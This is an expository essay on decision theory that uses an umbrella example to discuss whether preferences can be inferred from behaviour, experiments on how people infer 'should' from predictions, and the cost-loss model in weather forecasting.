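Defeasible reasoning is least helpful where Ann's two rules disagree. Under both rules, she should carry the umbrella if the forecast rises from 15% to 25% and leave it at home if the forecast falls to 5%. While it stays at 15%, an adviser who follows Buchak's cautious rule and one who maximizes expected utility will give Ann opposite advice, although neither has overlooked anything about the weather or how much she minds getting wet.

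## Whether preferences can be learned from what people do

Both of those advisers already know how much Ann minds getting wet. Suppose instead that they have only a record of each morning's forecast and whether she took her umbrella. If a model could work out her cost-loss ratio from that record, it would learn her preferences the way it learns other facts about the world, and nobody would have to supply them.

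Economists and computer scientists both try to infer preferences from behaviour. Economists call this dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning, with "reward" as their word for utility. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that both approaches assume people choose whatever maximizes their expected reward, given their beliefs. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes they then recommended were 16–24% better by the researchers' own measure of quality.

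A model could also copy people's habits, but habits are less useful than preferences when something changes. Suppose Ann buys a folding umbrella that is less trouble to carry than her old one. Her old habit would be to leave it at home when the chance of rain is 15%. Someone who knows that she minds a soaking ten times as much as carrying the new umbrella can work out that she should now carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%.

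### Ann and Dora

If a woman takes an umbrella on a morning with a 30% forecast of rain, her choice shows only that her credence in rain is higher than her cost-loss ratio. She could be Ann, who believes the forecast and has a ratio of 0.2, or Dora, who thinks that forecasters exaggerate and puts the chance of rain at 10%, but has a ratio of only 0.05. Carrying an umbrella has a cost of 2 for each of them, and a soaking is a loss of 10 for Ann and 40 for Dora. Without an umbrella, Ann would lose $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ on average and Dora would lose $0.1 \times 40 = 4$, so both are better off carrying one.

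Observing Ann and Dora on more mornings helps to tell them apart. Suppose Dora always puts the chance of rain at a third of the forecast. She starts carrying an umbrella when the forecast reaches 15%, which she treats as a 5% chance, while Ann starts at 20%. On a day with an 18% forecast, Dora takes her umbrella and Ann doesn't.

But now suppose that a soaking costs Dora 30 instead of 40. She starts carrying at a forecast of 20%, just as Ann does, and no forecast will ever separate them. The loss each woman expects is her credence multiplied by the cost of a soaking, and dividing one by three while multiplying the other by three changes nothing:

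$$\frac{p}{3} \times 3L = pL$$

The difference still matters to an adviser, even though the two women's records are identical. At a forecast of 15%, both leave their umbrellas at home. Ann is right to, since she loses only 1.5 on average. If the forecast is accurate, Dora loses 4.5 on average, and the adviser should tell her to trust the forecast and take the umbrella.

### What each method assumes

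The simplest way to separate belief from preference is to assume that everyone believes the forecast. Someone's cost-loss ratio is then the chance of rain at which she starts carrying an umbrella. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions of this kind and calculates how many an observer must see to learn a person's preferences. It shows that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. If the forecast were always 0% or 100%, Ann and Ben would always act alike, but when it is 30%, one of them carries an umbrella and the other doesn't.

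An observer can also ask each woman, on a morning with a 30% forecast, how likely she thinks rain is, and Dora will say 10%. Relying on her answer assumes that she is honest, knows what she believes and uses percentages as the observer does. The observer could test her answer by offering a bet on rain, but only if a dollar is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one.

Real people also forget things and change their minds, so researchers usually assume that they choose the better act more often than not, and more reliably when more is at stake. Both fields arrive at the same formula by different routes. Economists suppose that the person sees something the observer misses, while computer scientists add a term to the reward that favours variety. In the simplest case, the probability of an act is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. At 30%, this gives

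$$P(\text{carry}) = \frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2} + e^{-3}} \approx 0.73$$

for Ann. She carries the umbrella on about 73% of such mornings, and on half of them when the forecast is 20%, so an observer can still find her ratio.

This works when mistakes are random but not when they are systematic. Ben copies Ann on 90% of the days when she takes an umbrella, so he also seems to start carrying one when the chance of rain reaches about 20%. An observer who assumes that his mistakes are random will conclude that he minds the rain as much as Ann does. When the chance of rain is 30%, the observer will advise him to carry an umbrella, although by his own utilities he should leave it at home.

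People's circumstances can mislead an observer too. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, points out that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or a lack of transport. Similarly, Ann may go out in a downpour without her umbrella because her brother has borrowed it.

A person may also still be learning. Someone new to a rainy city might carry an umbrella every day until she finds out how light the rain usually is. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone learn in this way. They prove that some methods recover the learner's preferences in some settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

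A common remedy for these problems is to observe people in several environments, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists among the ways to narrow down the many rewards that fit the same behaviour. But some ambiguity remains however many environments are used.

### A maximizer and a minimizer who act alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the observer every advantage. The observer knows how the world works and can already predict what the person will do in every situation, so further watching adds nothing. The remaining task is to split the behaviour, $\pi$, into two parts. One is a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad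 habits. A split fits if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$.

Many other splits fit as well. Here are four for Ann, who carries her umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would serve her wants at 30% |
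|---|---|---|
| To avoid a soaking (−10) and, less urgently, the umbrella (−2) | She takes the act with the highest expected utility | Carrying the umbrella |
| A soaking (10) and, less urgently, the umbrella (2) | She takes the act with the lowest expected utility | Leaving it at home |
| Nothing | She carries an umbrella above 20%, whatever she wants | Nothing in particular |
| To do whatever she in fact does | She takes the act with the highest expected utility | Whatever she was going to do |

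The second row describes someone who loves getting wet and is perfectly bad at arranging it. Reversing the utilities alone would reverse which act is best, as the earlier proof about reversed signs showed. Here the planner is reversed too, and the two reversals cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

At every forecast, a perfect maximizer of one reward acts exactly like a perfect minimizer of its opposite.

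An observer who can't rule out any of these can't safely advise Ann. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing result that any policy a helper follows will, for at least one possible reward, fall short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. A helper who tossed a coin between Ann's two acts would never fall short by more than that.

Scientists generally prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but simplicity hardly distinguishes the first row from the second, even though the second seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a split's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second row needs only the first row's program and two minus signs, so the two are almost equally complex. The last two rows are among the simplest splits available. Any split that fits Ann must contain enough information to generate her behaviour,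 so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The last two rows need only that program and a few extra lines, such as "want nothing" or "want whatever this program does".

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true split could be written in one character. Penalizing running time as well as program length doesn't help much.

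Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the split most people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this by pointing out how much detail a sensible account of human bias would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of every such bias in every situation. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, as they do about Allais's gambles.

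This shows that the sensible split is complicated, but not that anything shorter would generate the same behaviour. If wanting and planning are real parts of how the brain works, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may well contain both. The conjecture could therefore be false, but even then the second row of the table would be almost as simple as the first.

### What a normative assumption adds

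Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which it can't get from observation alone. One such assumption is that people mostly do what gets them what they want, which rules out the second row of the table. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

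Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, shows how much work an assumption like this can do. His aim is to find utility functions in a purely physical world, where nothing comes with a label that marks it as an agent. He uses Bayes' theorem:

$$P(u \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(x)}$$

Here $x$ is a physical structure and $u$ is a utility function it might have. Simpler utility functions get a higher prior probability $P(u)$. $P(x \mid u)$ is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximize $u$ would choose $x$.

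Suppose an observer starts out thinking that Ann is equally likely to have her real utilities or the reversed ones. Under the formula for imperfect choosers, someone with her real utilities carries an umbrella on 73% of mornings with a 30% forecast, and someone with the reversed utilities on 27%. Each such morning that Ann carries one multiplies the odds in favour of her real utilities by about 2.7, so after ten the odds are about 22,000 to 1. But if the observer had assumed that people tend to choose the *worse* act, the same ten mornings would have given odds of about 22,000 to 1 for the reversed utilities.

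One might try to avoid such assumptions by looking inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats almost anything Bob could hold, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. She might want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he is so confident. Both explanations make her perfectly rational, but they give her exactly opposite preferences in this hand.

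If Alice were a computer program whose parts meant what their names suggest, an observer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Nothing in a human brain has such a name, so the observer would first need to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows a gap between what people do and what they want. They call this an instance of Hume's problem, but that isn't quite right, because the gap comes before the one between wants and obligations. Ann's reward function represents what she wants, and that alone doesn't establish what she ought to do. Some of the assumptions that close the gap between what people do and what they want seem to be ordinary psychology, such as the claim that most people dislike being cold and wet.

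Some inferences about preferences involve an "ought". If Ben carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30% because his neighbour Ann does, he may be making a mistake, or he may enjoy matching her. To call it a mistake, an observer needs a view about how Ben should choose.

The same question arises when someone tries to change what people do. Suppose an umbrella company sends Ann frightening advertisements until she carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 5%. She may still be rational and now mind the rain more, or she may want the same things as before and the company has interfered with how she acts on them. Both descriptions fit everything she does, but the company owes her an apology only if the second is true.

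### Working back from preferences to beliefs

An observer who knows what an agent wants can infer what it believes from its choices. Levine describes a theorem of this kind by Richens and Everitt. They imagine an agent with a known utility function, and an observer who changes parts of its environment, tells it about each change and watches how it responds. The observer looks for the points at which the agent switches from one act to another. The two acts have equal expected utility at such a point, so the observer can write this equality as an equation and solve it for a probability.

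For example, suppose an observer knows that carrying an umbrella costs Ann 2 and a soaking costs her 10, but not how well she thinks her umbrella works. The observer has a machine that controls the chance of rain, and tells Ann each day how it is set. She starts carrying the umbrella at 25% instead of 20%. If $q$ is the probability she gives to the umbrella failing in the rain and leaving her soaked, the two acts tie when

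$$2 + 0.25 \times q \times 10 = 0.25 \times 10$$

This gives $q = 0.2$, so Ann must think that the umbrella fails one time in five.

Richens and Everitt prove that the method works for almost all decision problems of a certain type. If the agent always responds optimally, its choices determine the relevant causes and probabilities exactly. If it falls slightly short, the errors are small. The theorem requires that the agent's act not change the parts of the environment that affect its score. Ann's case meets this requirement because her umbrella has no effect on the rain. Levine stresses that the theorem doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents this model internally.

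Knowing Ann's utilities is essential, because someone who didn't know them could explain her switch at 25% equally well by assuming a perfect umbrella and a soaking that lowers her utility by only 8. Levine notes that nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions, even in principle.

### An experiment with language-model agents

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate beliefs from preferences in the language model gpt-oss-20b. The model had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal in a small grid drawn in text, moving one square at a time in one of four directions. The researchers analysed 200 runs with 3,194 steps in total. At each step they recorded the move the model chose after reasoning in writing and the move it chose when they forced it to answer without reasoning.

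To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained small classifiers on its internal activity to predict its position and whether it had the key. To estimate its preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning. They gave each possible state of the grid a value based on the model's internal activity, and assumed that the model was more likely to make moves that led to more valuable states. They then adjusted the values to fit the model's moves in some states and tested them on its moves in others.

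The values correctly predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after reasoning. Random guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time. Okcu and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the moves made without reasoning were much less evenly spread over the four directions. Always guessing the most common move would beat 25%, so the 29.2% may be only weak evidence that the values predict those moves.

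In a separate experiment on a grid with four rooms, the method's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0% when the researchers replaced the model's own moves with the best possible ones and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. The model's internal activity therefore contained enough information to rank the moves well, but the moves it made didn't follow that ranking closely.

The researchers also measured how much expected value the model lost by not choosing the best move, given its estimated beliefs and values. (Ann would lose 1 if she left her umbrella at home with a 30% chance of rain.) The average loss fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the classifiers were less accurate at reading the model's position after reasoning. In three cases the model walked into a wall, but it correctly said the way was blocked when the researchers asked about that direction separately.

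Nobody would infer from those three cases that the model prefers to walk into walls, partly because the researchers set the task and know what counts as doing it well. An observer without that knowledge would have to decide whether each collision reflected a preference or was a mistake.

The study shows that inferring preferences from behaviour can work poorly even in a tiny world without chance, where researchers know every state and the best move in each. Okcu and colleagues tested one fairly small model with a method that looks only one step ahead, so a better method might predict more of the moves. They say that they recovered an inferred preference structure, not the model's true values. Even perfect prediction wouldn't have been enough to identify those values, because a reward for doing whatever the model does would also predict every move.

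### Whether the gap has only moved

One could simply make the assumptions needed to learn preferences from observation. In an assistance game, for example, a machine assumes that a person has a utility function and learns about it by interacting with her. It starts out uncertain which function she has, but doesn't allow for the possibility that she has none. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it", because assuming that a utility function can represent what people value is already a normative commitment. He also thinks the assumption is false, because he accepts Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

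This argument treats two assumptions as one. The first, that Ann's preferences fit a utility function, is a claim about Ann that her answers could refute. The second, that a helper should choose whatever that function ranks highest, is a claim about what ought to be done. Spizzirri is right that data about Ann's choices can't establish the second. Berlin's point, if correct, counts against the first, but it is a weak objection when the choice is between a wet coat and a full hand.

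An adviser doesn't need a theory of all Ann's values to advise her about umbrellas. Ann can say that she would take one if the chance of rain were at least 20%, and the adviser can compare that figure with the forecast. Spizzirri allows that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, and a weather app that asks for one number is a very limited tool.

However, this reply gives up on finding preferences by observation. Ann supplies the 20%, and the app still needs a rule to follow her answer. Spizzirri counts stated preferences as descriptive data, like any other record of what people do. Someone who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding of the question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions.

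So in the umbrella case, the gap has moved to the premise that Ann should decide how much rain is worth an umbrella, and hardly anyone would object to it.

The premise is less helpful when what Ann says conflicts with what she does. Suppose she tells the app 20%, but her record shows that she takes the umbrella whenever the forecast is above 12%. She may have misjudged how much she minds the rain, in which case the app should use 12%. Or she may be more nervous on her doorstep than she thinks is sensible, in which case it should keep using 20%. The app can't work out from the record which explanation is right, but it could show her the record and ask which figure she wants to go by.

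## How people infer "should" from predictions

Most people who advise Ann never ask her for a figure. They know an umbrella will keep her dry, so they tell her she should take one. Hume noticed that writers on morals made this kind of inference without explaining it. *Deontic introduction* (Elqayam, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) reports five experiments on whether ordinary people do the same. The researchers call the inference "deontic introduction" because it introduces a deontic word, such as "should", "must" or "may", into the conclusion when the premises contain none.

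Psychologists already knew that people reason well with words like "should" once they have them. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 8 and 5. People choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is an 8 on the other." Only about 10% make the right choice, A and 5. About three-quarters choose correctly when the cards represent drinkers in a bar and the task is to catch anyone breaking the drinking-age law. Evans and Elqayam (2018) point out in *How and why we reason from is to ought* that the tasks differ, since the first is about whether a rule is true and the second about whether people are obeying it. Neither task explains how people come to have such rules.

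### From olive oil to "should"

Evans and Elqayam's main example is Tom, who is cooking an Italian dinner for his wedding anniversary. If he uses an olive oil from the small town of Fontignani, the dinner will taste better. They expect most people to agree that Tom ought to use the oil, and explain this by a chain of four inferences, most of which people make without noticing:

| Step | Tom's case | Counterpart in Ann's decision |
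|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | Using the oil will make the dinner taste better | The probability of staying dry, given that she carries the umbrella |
| Goal inference | A better taste is good | The utility of staying dry |
| Value transference | Using the oil is good | The expected utility of carrying the umbrella |
| Deontic bridging | Tom should use the oil | The bridge principle that she ought to do what has the highest expected utility |

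The match is weakest at the third step. In the chain, the act gets its value from one outcome, which isn't weighed against anything else. Someone who reasoned only from "If Ann carries the umbrella, she will stay dry" would therefore tell her to carry it even if the chance of rain were only 1%.

Evans and Elqayam regard the first three steps as descriptive, though full of evaluative content, and place the move to "ought" at the fourth. But the second step, "A better taste is good", is ambiguous. It could mean that Tom wants a better taste, which is a fact about Tom, or that a better taste is worth having, which already goes beyond the facts. The difference hardly matters with olive oil, because nearly everyone wants a good dinner and approves of wanting one, but it would matter in a story about someone who wants to poison his neighbour.

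### Experiments on everyday advice

All five 2015 experiments had the same basic design. Participants read a short story about someone, followed by a sentence that linked an act to a good, bad or neutral outcome, such as "If Lisa buys the booklet, she will pass the exam." They then rated how strongly different conclusions followed. Six were that Lisa must, should or may buy the booklet, or that she must not, should not or need not. Two were predictions that she is or isn't going to buy it. Ratings suited the subject better than a choice between "valid" and "invalid" because everyday arguments vary in strength.

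In the first two experiments, people inferred that a person should act if the outcome would be good and shouldn't if it would be bad. For example, if pulling a dog's tail will get you bitten, you shouldn't pull it. How strongly the conclusion seemed to follow depended on how strong the causal link was between the act and the outcome.

In the later experiments, Elqayam and colleagues added information meant to break the chain of inference at a particular point. They told participants that the Fontignani oil was past its best, to weaken the causal link. They said the oil would give Tom an allergic reaction, to undermine the value of the outcome. They also said the producers use intensive farming that harms the environment, which introduced a conflicting rule meant to block the last step. All three additions made people less willing to infer that Tom should use the oil. Similarly, people infer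 that Sue should take malaria pills on her safari, but withdraw that conclusion when they learn that the pills are fakes made of sugar.

Wilkinson, Elqayam and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals and Normative Rules*, adapted the stories from the last of these experiments and measured the effect of a conflicting rule. In their version, Martin has bought a cheaper oil and served his girlfriend greasy pasta. He tells her that the dish would have tasted better with the oil from Fontignani. One group of participants read only this, and another also read about the farming. Both groups rated the conclusions for five such stories on a scale from 1 ("definitely does not follow") to 7 ("definitely follows"):

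| Conclusion | Without the conflicting rule | With it |
|---|---|---|
| He must | 4.31 | 2.96 |
| He should | 5.55 | 3.80 |
| He may | 5.37 | 4.93 |
| He must not | 1.96 | 2.76 |
| He should not | 2.06 | 3.09 |
| He need not | 2.93 | 3.54 |

After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found reliable differences for "must", "should" and "should not". The sample was small. They recruited 78 people and kept 62, but the degrees of freedom in their tests imply that they analysed only 53.

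The 1.75-point fall in the rating for "should" is hard to explain if participants understood the word in Finlay's relative sense. Intensive farming doesn't make pasta taste worse, so "In order for the pasta to taste better, Martin should use the oil" is as true after the news about farming as before it. Finlay could reply that the news introduces a second end, so hearers no longer take the sentence to be only about taste. Participants still rated "should" above "should not", so they didn't treat the environmental rule as decisive. They seem to have weighed taste against the rule, although the task didn't ask them to.

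The same information also changed what participants expected Martin to do. On a 7-point scale, their rating of how likely he was to use the oil in future fell from 5.95 to 4.48, and their rating of his regret fell from 5.61 to 4.44. They presumably assumed that Martin cared about the environment, though the story didn't specify whether he did.

This is close to a replication of the 2015 result, but it isn't independent because all four of its authors had worked on the original paper. Nearly all the participants lived in Britain, the United States or Canada. According to Evans and Elqayam, nobody had studied deontic introduction across cultures by 2018.

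### Moral dilemmas

People don't always need to work out a "should" from consequences, because they may already have a rule that applies. Philosophers call moral judgments based on consequences utilitarian and those based on existing duties deontological. Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought*, predicted that information that weakens deontic introduction would also weaken utilitarian judgments but have little effect on deontological ones.

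In one of their dilemmas, an anthropologist is working with a religious sect whose beliefs limit how much fruit and vegetables its members eat, and many of them have scurvy. If he gets them to eat more fruit and vegetables, he will save them from scurvy but act against their beliefs. Participants rated how strongly it followed that he must, should or may change the sect's diet, and how morally right that would be. They answered the same questions about respecting the sect's beliefs. Asking about the two acts separately avoided a problem with the usual runaway trolley dilemmas, in which people choose between acting and doing nothing, so choosing one means rejecting the other.

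The researchers analysed 95 of the 116 participants in the first experiment. Some read that the sect's members had a rare allergy, so that fruit and vegetables could kill them, and some read that the anthropologists' code of practice requires respect for informants' beliefs. The second experiment kept 188 of its 235 participants, though the degrees of freedom imply that the main tests used about 160. It replaced the allergy with information about causes. One group learned that the sect's staple shellfish stops the body absorbing vitamin C, so the new diet wouldn't work. Another learned that beef liver, which the sect's beliefs allow, would work too. A third learned that the diet was the only cure and that it worked quickly.

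The effect sizes below are values of partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that an effect explains, excluding the variation due to other effects in the analysis. They measure how differently the added information affected the ratings of the two acts.

| Added information | Moral rightness | Strength of the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: allergy | 0.101 | 0.153 |
| Experiment 1: code of practice | 0.040 (p = 0.054) | 0.101 |
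| Experiment 2: causes | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Experiment 2: code of practice | 0.065 | 0.195 |

In the first experiment, both kinds of information lowered the ratings for changing the diet and had no significant effect on how right it seemed to respect the sect's beliefs. In the second experiment, the causal information had a similar but weaker effect. The code of practice made it seem both more right to respect the beliefs and less right to change the diet, a combination the researchers hadn't predicted. Elqayam and colleagues suggest that these participants were more aware of the conflict between the two acts.

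The results for "should" are less clear than the overall pattern. In the second experiment, learning about the shellfish changed the deontological "should" (p = 0.004) more clearly than the utilitarian one (p = 0.013, only marginal after correcting for multiple comparisons). The code of practice had no significant effect on either. The results for "must", "must not" and "need not" matched the prediction better.

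A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may also be that participants answered each question using only the facts about the act it mentioned. The allergy, the shellfish and the liver all concern changing the diet, and none of the added information was about what would happen if Ben respected the sect's beliefs. The researchers point out that Ben can't do both, so anything that counts against one act should count in favour of the other, and they describe the failure to see this as a kind of framing effect. To show that deontological judgments ignore consequences, an experiment would need to change the consequences of respecting the beliefs.

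The two kinds of causal information also had different effects, which expected utility wouldn't predict. In Ann's case they are equivalent. When rain has a 30% chance, her umbrella prevents an average loss of 3. If it fails on half of wet days, or if it always works but a friend drives her home on half of wet days, it prevents an average loss of only 1.5, which is less than the 2 she loses by carrying it. In the dilemma, beef liver would cure the sect without offending anyone, so it removes Ben's reason to change the diet about as thoroughly as the shellfish does. Yet learning about the liver affected the ratings slightly less than learning about the shellfish. People may pay more attention to whether a means works than to whether anyone needs it, but the difference was small and the researchers didn't test it directly.

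### From "good" to "ought"

Only the last step of the chain, from "good" to "should", needs a bridge principle. Soria-Ruiz, Maldonado and Stojanovic (2022), in *Good and Ought in Argumentation*, tested this step separately, using arguments about COVID-19. One argument had the premise that wearing a mask in public is good to prevent the spread of the virus, and the conclusion that you ought to wear one to prevent its spread. Another swapped the premise and the conclusion. Participants decided whether each argument made sense.

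People had strong opinions about masks, which could affect how they judged the arguments, so half of the topics were ones nobody could have an opinion on, such as "what Mr. Jackson proposed". At the end, participants marked each premise as true, false or uncertain. The researchers recruited 43 people and excluded 10 who did badly on control questions, such as whether a rise in cases in France implies a rise in every European country.

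The remaining 33 participants mostly accepted arguments in both directions, but they were more willing to go from "good" to "ought". The fitted statistical model estimates that a typical participant would accept about 92% of arguments from "good" to "ought" and 73% of those from "ought" to "good", averaging over their views of the premises. Participants accepted nearly all arguments when they believed the premise, and about half in each direction when they thought it was false. The two directions differed most when participants weren't sure about the premise.

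This dependence on the premise is a reason not to treat the answers as judgments of validity, because a valid argument stays valid when its premise is false. The argument "Drinking bleach is good to prevent the spread of COVID-19, therefore you ought to drink bleach to prevent it" has the same form as the argument about masks.

Soria-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that "good" is about what is beneficial in general and "ought" is about what is beneficial in the present circumstances. Inferring "ought" from "good" would then be like inferring that a particular dog has four legs because dogs have four legs, which is usually safe. The umbrella example fits this account quite well, since carrying an umbrella is a good way to stay dry even on a cloudless morning, when nobody ought to bother carrying one.

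Another kind of exception comes from the linguist Daniel Lassiter. If your friend is ill and needs help cleaning her apartment, you ought to help. Helping and also baking her a cake would be even better, but you don't have to bake the cake. So "good" doesn't guarantee "ought", although participants found that inference more convincing than the reverse. Part of the difficulty is that goodness comes in degrees, whereas an act is normally either obligatory or not. A bridge principle therefore has to specify how good an act must be before someone ought to do it.

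The study also does not resolve the question about detaching. The researchers added the phrase "to prevent the spread of COVID-19" to every premise and conclusion so that participants would read the statements as being about means to that end. People who accepted the arguments inferred an instrumental "ought" from a claim that something was a good means. Their answers do not show that they would have accepted "You ought to wear a mask" without the added phrase.

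### Whether a natural inference is a good one

The experiments leave little doubt that people infer "should" from sentences that don't contain it. There is also fairly good evidence that they rely on a value missing from the premises. For example, people infer that Lisa should buy the booklet from "If Lisa buys the booklet, she will pass the exam", although the sentence doesn't include the claim that passing is good. When the outcome is bad, they infer that she should not buy it.

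None of this makes the inference valid, as Evans and Elqayam agree. They accept the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's proof that no relevant normative conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. People withdraw the conclusion when they learn about fake pills, which fits Quintelier and Zijlstra's idea that such inferences are defeasible. But a participant's rating can show only that the premises seem to support the conclusion.

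Evans and Elqayam defend the inference as useful. Someone who sees another person burned by a hot stove can form the rule "if a stove is hot, do not touch it" without getting burned. People can also pass on such rules, which they can't do with habits. Evans and Elqayam think the ability to make new rules gave human beings an evolutionary advantage. The inference doesn't preserve truth, but they don't see this as an objection because they think norms aren't true or false. They conclude that it is "entirely rational and appropriate" for people to form rules in this way.

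That conclusion about how it is appropriate to reason rests on a claim about what serves people's goals, so it needs its own bridge principle. Evans and Elqayam are well placed to notice this, since they became interested in the subject after they saw other psychologists use data about how people reason to draw conclusions about how they ought to.

The habit is also more useful in some cases than in others. Evans and Elqayam suggest that deontic introduction may explain Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had done so. On this account, they inferred "I ought to say the same thing" from "Everyone else says this line is longer." Ann's neighbour Ben may be reasoning similarly when he sees her umbrella and goes back for his own.

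Someone who didn't know Ben could make the same mistake on his behalf. Most people who were told only that he will stay dry if he carries an umbrella would probably infer that he should carry one. This is bad advice at a 30% chance of rain, because they have assumed a dislike of getting wet that is closer to Ann's than to Ben's.

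## Whether a forecast can be kept free of values

Weather forecasters who advise the public to carry umbrellas have to assume how much people mind the rain, because they can't ask every reader. Meteorologists have long known that they can avoid this assumption by giving only the probability of rain and letting readers decide what to do based on their own preferences.

### The cost-loss model in meteorology

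The rule that Ann should carry her umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds her cost-loss ratio is older than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model behind it to a 1922 paper by Ångström. J. C. Thompson of the U.S. Weather Bureau took up the model in a 1952 paper on the "operational deficiencies" of categorical forecasts, which say "rain" or "no rain" without a probability. Glahn (2004), whom Thompson helped to hire, counts this paper and a 1955 paper by Thompson and Glenn Brier among the field's landmarks.

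In *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, a report for NASA, Thompson (1972) explains that a forecaster who has to choose between "rain" and "no rain" needs a working assumption about the risks people face. In practice, the forecaster assumes the same "average" ratio of the cost of protection to the potential loss for everyone. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, attributes this to the fact that a whole community has to use the same forecast. Carter also points out that a forecaster who simply predicts whichever outcome is more likely is assuming a ratio of 0.5.

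At a 30% chance of rain, such a forecaster predicts "no rain". This suits Ben, who should leave his umbrella at home anyway, but if Ann relies on it, she loses 3 on average instead of 2. Many businesses would do much worse. In the studies Richardson collects, the cost-loss ratio is about 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.03 for drying raisins. A raisin grower who trusts "no rain" when the chance of rain is 30% loses, on average, ten times what it would cost to protect the crop.

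Thompson estimated that perfect decisions about the weather would save the American economy another $739 million a year. He attributed $322 million of this to better use of forecasts at their existing accuracy, which forecasters could make possible by stating how uncertain their forecasts were. These figures are rough because many of the businesses he surveyed had only guessed at their losses. The economists Nelson and Winter had already concluded, in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions* (1960), that better communication alone could make forecasts more valuable.

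In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that reliable probabilities are worth more than categorical forecasts, and more than the long-run frequency of rain, at every cost-loss ratio. He called probabilities reliable if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and so on. Unreliable probabilities are not always worth more, but in his examples moderately unreliable ones were still better for most users.

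This is strong support for the division of labour. If the probabilities are reliable, the forecaster doesn't need to know who will use them.

### What a forecast is worth to Ann and to Ben

To measure how useful a forecast is, meteorologists compare what it saves a user with what a perfect forecast would save. Richardson defines the relative value as

$$V = \frac{E_C - E_F}{E_C - E_P}$$

Here $E_F$ is the user's average loss with the forecast, $E_P$ the average loss with a perfect forecast, and $E_C$ the average loss for someone who knows only how often it rains. A score of 1 means the forecast is as good for the user as a perfect one, and 0 means it is no better than knowing only how often it rains.

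Suppose that it rains on 30% of days where Ann and Ben live. Without a forecast, Ann does best to carry her umbrella every day and lose 2 a day, while Ben does best never to carry one and lose 1.5 a day on average. With a perfect forecast, each would carry an umbrella only on wet days and lose an average of $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ a day. A forecast can therefore reduce the average daily loss by at most 1.4 for Ann and 0.9 for Ben.

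Now imagine two forecasters, both perfectly reliable, who divide up the days differently:

| | Ann's average loss | Relative value for Ann | Ben's average loss | Relative value for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first gives a 10% chance on a fifth of days and 35% on the rest | 1.8 | 14% | 1.5 | 0 |
| The second gives a 25% chance on three-quarters of days and 45% on the rest | 2 | 0 | 1.44 | 7% |

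The first forecaster helps Ann, who can leave her umbrella at home on the 10% days, but never gives Ben a reason to take his. The second helps Ben, who can take his umbrella on the 45% days, but Ann would still take hers every day. Ann and Ben would therefore prefer different forecasters, even though neither forecaster has made a mistake.

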